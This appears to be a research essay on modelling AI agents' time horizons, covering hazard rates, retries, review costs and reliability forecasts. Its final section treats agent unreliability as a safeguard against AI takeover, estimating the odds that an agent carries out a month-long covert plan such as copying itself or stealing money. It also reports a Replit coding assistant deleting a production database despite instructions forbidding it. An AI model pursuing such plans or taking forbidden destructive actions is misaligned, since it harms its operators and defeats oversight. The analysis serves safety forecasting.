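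Suppose an agent has a 40-hour half-life, meaning an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person 40 hours. Under a constant hazard rate, its error rate would have to fall 50-fold, or halve between five and six times, for it to have the same chance on a task that takes a working year of 2,000 hours. This improvement can seem out of reach or trivial, depending on how it is described. The agent would have to be 99.9994% reliable for every minute of human work, but it is already 99.971% reliable, so it needs less than 0.03 percentage points more. How hard that is depends on how quickly errors have been halving and what resources each halving takes.

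### The cost of trying again

An agent doesn't have to succeed the first time if something can check its work. Suppose attempts are independent, each one runs to the end, and a perfect check is available only then. If the agent's half-life is h, an attempt at a task of length t succeeds with probability 2^(−t/h), so the agent needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average. If it can instead check its work after every half-life and redo only the part that failed, each part takes two attempts on average.

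| Task length in half-lives | Attempts with a check only at the end | Total work, in half-lives | Total work with a check every half-life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 160 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 20 |

With regular checks, the work grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than exponentially, because the agent doesn't have to start again from the beginning after a failure.

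More frequent checks waste less work but cost more themselves. If each check costs as much as v hours of the agent's work, and the agent checks every c hours, the cost per hour of finished work is

((c + v) / c) × 2^(c/h)

For an agent with a 12-hour half-life and a check that takes the equivalent of 10 minutes of work, the expected total work is lowest with a check about every hour and 37 minutes. A 60-hour task then takes about 73 hours of work, compared with 122 hours with a check every half-life and 1,925 hours with a single check at the end.

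The shape of the hazard rate matters most when checks are rare. On a task five times as long as the 50% horizon, a Weibull curve with shape 0.6 implies about 6 attempts, compared with 32 for a constant hazard rate. If the hazard rate rose with a shape of 1.9, as Zhao estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 under the prefix assumption, the task would take about 2.5 million attempts. With a check after every 50% horizon, each part would take two attempts in all three cases, provided that the agent starts each part afresh. Zhao's arithmetic experiment suggests that it sometimes can, but the second half in that experiment started from a correct intermediate value. On a real project, someone would have to verify that value.

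Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also raise the average number of attempts needed to complete a task. In the mixture that produces METR's curve with a slope of 1, every task has a constant hazard rate, but some rates are much higher than others. At the 50% horizon, the chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The average number of attempts needed is infinite, because the rare tasks with a tiny chance of success take so many. If every task had the average 50% chance of success, the average would be two attempts.

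If people give up on a task after ten attempts, as they might in practice, the agent solves 10 out of 11 tasks in this mixture and uses 3.2 attempts for every task solved. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each attempt, the same limit would let the agent solve 99.9% of them, at about two attempts each. The infinite average therefore matters less than it seems to, but the agent still can't solve the last tasks in a reasonable number of attempts.

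### When a person has to check the result

Economic models based on the half-life compare an agent's cost per success with a person's wage. The person's cost rises in proportion to task length. The agent's cost rises faster because it includes the cost of failed attempts, so beyond some length the person is cheaper.

Let one attempt by the agent cost some fraction of what a person would charge for the whole task. Let a reviewer spend either no time on each attempt or a fifth of the time the task would take a person, at the same wage. The table shows the longest task on which the agent is still cheaper, as a multiple of its 50% horizon:

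| Cost of one attempt | Human review | Constant hazard rate | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of the person's | none | 3.3 | 7.4 |
| 1% | none | 6.6 | 23 |
| 10% | a fifth of the task's length | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 1% | a fifth | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| nothing | a fifth | 2.3 | 4.1 |

Under a constant hazard rate, making the AI ten times cheaper increases the break-even length surprisingly little. Without review, the length doubles, as it would if the horizon doubled. With review, it grows by about a third, and making the AI free adds hardly anything more because the reviewer's time is already the main cost.

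A falling hazard rate raises every limit on profitable task length. Without review, an agent that costs 1% as much as a person could profitably attempt tasks 23 times as long as its horizon. Responding to a model of this kind, Ord suggested that with a declining hazard rate, the cost of human checking may rule out long tasks, rather than the cost of the AI. This is consistent with the table, where the Weibull limit with review never exceeds 4.1 horizons.

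The Weibull column calls for the same caution as the success curves it is based on. If κ is below 1 because some tasks are easy and others hard, the figures hold for an agent that tries each task once and moves on. An agent that must finish every task will keep working on the hard ones, so it will cost more than the table implies.

Splitting the work changes the result more than any of these prices does. If the reviewer can check the work in short pieces, the agent repeats little of it, and the cost of review falls towards a fifth of the person's wage, however long the whole task is. Software suits this approach because automatic tests can do much of the checking. In these models, people stay cheaper longest for work that only an expert can judge, and only when it is finished.

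### Forecasts at 50% and at 99%

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses a typical method to forecast horizons. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% and 80% horizons against release date, then extends the line to estimate when horizons will reach a working day (8 hours), week (40), month (167) and year (2,000). It resamples the models 10,000 times to see how much the result depends on which ones are in the sample. It omits models with 50% horizons above 16 hours, so the strongest models do not affect the fit. It presents the dates as what follows if the trend continues, not as a forecast of when agents will replace products.

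Faisal reported a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. If that pace continued, a rough extrapolation is that the horizon would reach a month of human work in about seven months and a year of it in about 20. If the doubling time returned to seven months, these would take about 14 and 40 months.

The hazard rate doesn't enter this calculation, a point Pranay Mahendrakar made in an October 2026 preprint, *Three hazards under one horizon*. As Zhao cites it, the preprint argues that the trend in 50% horizons barely depends on which account of failure is right, but that every forecast at high reliability does. It also argues that the constant-hazard model, a model in which steps get worse, and METR's log-logistic curve describe different levels of the same data. If so, the success of one would not refute the others.

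Each cell below shows the time between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the higher-reliability horizon reaching the same length, assuming horizons double every 3.6 months. The log-logistic column uses the formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) for the horizon at a success rate of p, which is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

| Success rate | Constant hazard rate | Log-logistic, β = 0.84 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
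| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 6 months | 9 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 1.8 years | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
| 99.9% | 2.8 years | 3.6 years | 4.7 years |

The choice of curve shifts the date for 80% success by four months and the date for 99.9% by almost two years. At seven months per doubling, all these times would nearly double. By comparison, reasonable estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon differed by a factor of about 1.5, or only two months of progress at the faster pace.

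The forecasts also assume that the shape of the curve stays fixed as models improve. If κ rose from 0.6 to 1 and the 50% horizon did not change, the 99% horizon would become 17 times as long, but the agent would do worse on tasks beyond its 50% horizon. Ord pointed out that, for a given 50% horizon, a low κ helps on very long tasks and hurts on short ones. A low κ is therefore better for someone who wants an agent to attempt month-long projects and discard the failures, while a high κ is better for someone who wants it to process invoices.

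I think Mahendrakar's claim is right for horizons that METR can measure well. It is weaker for frontier models, whose 50% horizons are longer than most of the tasks and are estimated by extending a curve past them.

### Growth faster than exponential

All these dates assume a constant doubling time, but *METR Time Horizons* estimates that it had already halved, to about 3.5 months, for models released in 2024 and 2025. This could be a one-time speedup caused by a new way of training models, or part of a steady acceleration.

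The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, took steady acceleration seriously in its 2025 forecast, modelling a version in which each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the next takes 3.2, then 2.9, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. The horizon would therefore exceed any finite length within three years. Under the Weibull curve, the wait for 99% reliability would fall from 3.1 years to 2.

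There are decent reasons to expect something like this, though not a literal infinity. One is that later doublings may require fewer new skills. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require some, while someone who can do a three-month project probably already has most of the skills for a six-month one. The flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes would be a small example, if it does not come from the choice of tasks.

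Agents can also lengthen their horizon by recovering from errors. By the repair formula, the horizon doubles whenever the share of errors left unrepaired halves, so each doubling takes a smaller improvement than the last. An agent that repaired every error would have an infinite horizon, but errors that can't be undone and repairs that break something else prevent this. Under Cotra's idea of dividing large projects into pieces, project length would similarly stop being a limit, because once agents' horizons reached some length, they wouldn't need longer ones.

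AI that speeds up AI research would also shorten the doubling time, whatever the hazard rate does.

The recent trend gives this limited support. If the doubling time had been 3.5 months and had shrunk by 10% with each doubling, it would have been about 2.3 months a year later. Faisal's estimate for the latest models is 3.6 months. That looks more like a single change of pace than a continuing acceleration, but the two estimates use different models and tasks, and neither is precise enough to rule out a slow acceleration.

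*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human participants, rather than using a fixed success rate. This length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The trend suggested, with substantial uncertainty, that models would reach human-level horizons at every task length around 2026 or 2027.

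There is a good reason for a measure like this. A fixed 99% standard asks for far more than METR's human participants managed on long tasks. But the rapid growth doesn't require models to improve any faster than METR found. People's success falls more slowly with task length than models' success does. The two curves therefore cross at a shallow angle, and a small shift in one moves the crossing a long way. If both curves are log-logistic, with slopes β for the model and β_H for people, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon moves the crossing by

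β / (β − β_H) doublings

With slopes of 0.84 and 0.6, this is 3.5 doublings, nearly equal to the ratio of 6.8 months to 1.9 months (about 3.6). Ordinary exponential growth in the 50% horizon is enough to produce this result.

The same shallow angle makes the measure unstable. As the slopes approach each other, the crossing point moves toward infinity. This is how *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gets the number in its title, which is about 840,000 years. If people with better incentives could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 35.9 minutes. The estimated date for reaching human level moved much less, from early to late 2026. The author took this sensitivity as a reason to collect better human data, but it is also a reason not to read the 1.9-month doubling time as evidence of acceleration.

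### Whether reliability rises with capability

A longer 50% horizon should make an agent more reliable on any task of fixed length. But in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability over 24 months of releases brought only small gains in reliability.

They borrowed their definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, rather than equating it with success rates, and built twelve measures under four headings. Consistency is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar paths and cost similar amounts. Robustness is whether the agent copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded requests. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results. They scored safety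 separately from the overall average because good behaviour in 99% of runs could hide a disaster in the other 1%.

These measures can stay the same or get worse while the hazard rate falls. For consistency of outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues take the agent's success rate p on each task, calculate (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. An agent that always fails a task scores 100%, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores zero. If an agent with a constant hazard rate improves from a half-life of one hour to four, its success rate on a two-hour task rises from 25% to 71%, but its consistency on that task falls from 25% to 17%. With a half-life of eight hours, its consistency would be 46%, clearly above the original 25%.

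So the finding does not contradict METR's trend, in which 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace. Newer models fail less on a given task, but on this evidence they have not become much more uniform in their behaviour or much better at predicting when they will fail. People also tend to give better agents harder work. Someone who always assigns tasks at the agent's 50% horizon will see it fail half the time, however long that horizon is.

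The more predictable an agent's failures are, the less of its work people need to review. Someone has to check everything from an agent that is equally confident in its successes and its failures. If its confidence distinguished the two, it could send only the doubtful work to a person, and the break-even lengths in the table would be much better.

To show how demanding safety-critical work is, Rabanser and colleagues also cite US aviation regulators' target of no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. If an agent had to meet that rate for failures of any kind, per hour of human work, its half-life would have to grow from 40 hours to about 700 million. That is 24 doublings, which would take about seven years at 3.6 months each. The comparison overstates the requirement, since most failed tasks are not catastrophes, but it shows why errors could become rare enough for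 different jobs at very different times. The reading on which long tasks stay out of reach until errors become very rare describes safety-critical work well. The other reading has fit better for software that a test suite can check, because agents can fail often and still finish.

### Unreliable agents and AI takeover

Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that the gap between what models can do and how reliably they do it protects against a sudden AI takeover for now. For example, under the constant-hazard model, a plan that would take a person four weeks (160 working hours) spans four half-lives for an agent with a 40-hour half-life, so the agent would carry it out correctly about 6% of the time.

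Skorburg does not expect the protection to last, and nothing in the model suggests that it will. After three more doublings of the half-life, the same plan would succeed 71% of the time. With a declining hazard rate, the protection is weaker even today, since a κ of 0.6 gives the plan a 20% chance of success. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 48% under a constant hazard rate and 90% under the Weibull curve.

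Those last figures assume that a failed attempt has no consequences, which is doubtful for a plan that depends on secrecy. A coding agent can fail a test a hundred times and try again, but an agent caught copying itself or stealing money may not get a second attempt, and the other agents may face closer monitoring. Shared weaknesses would also make the ten attempts fail together more often than independent ones. However, a plan's length in human hours overstates its difficulty if the plan can survive mistakes or if people help with the parts that agents get wrong.

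Unreliability is also a poor safeguard because failures themselves do damage, and they can do so without a long task or a hidden aim. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

Skorburg is more worried about how the gap will close. Waymo's driverless taxis began in suburbs of Phoenix with new roads, a regular grid and predictable sunshine, and became reliable there before the company expanded to harder places. Skorburg expects that AI will mostly become reliable in a similar way, with people rebuilding their work around what the systems can handle. In the hazard models' terms, that means shorter tasks, more checkpoints and fewer decisions that only a person can judge. These changes also make retries easier, so companies have a reason to make them long before an agent can finish a month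 of work unaided.
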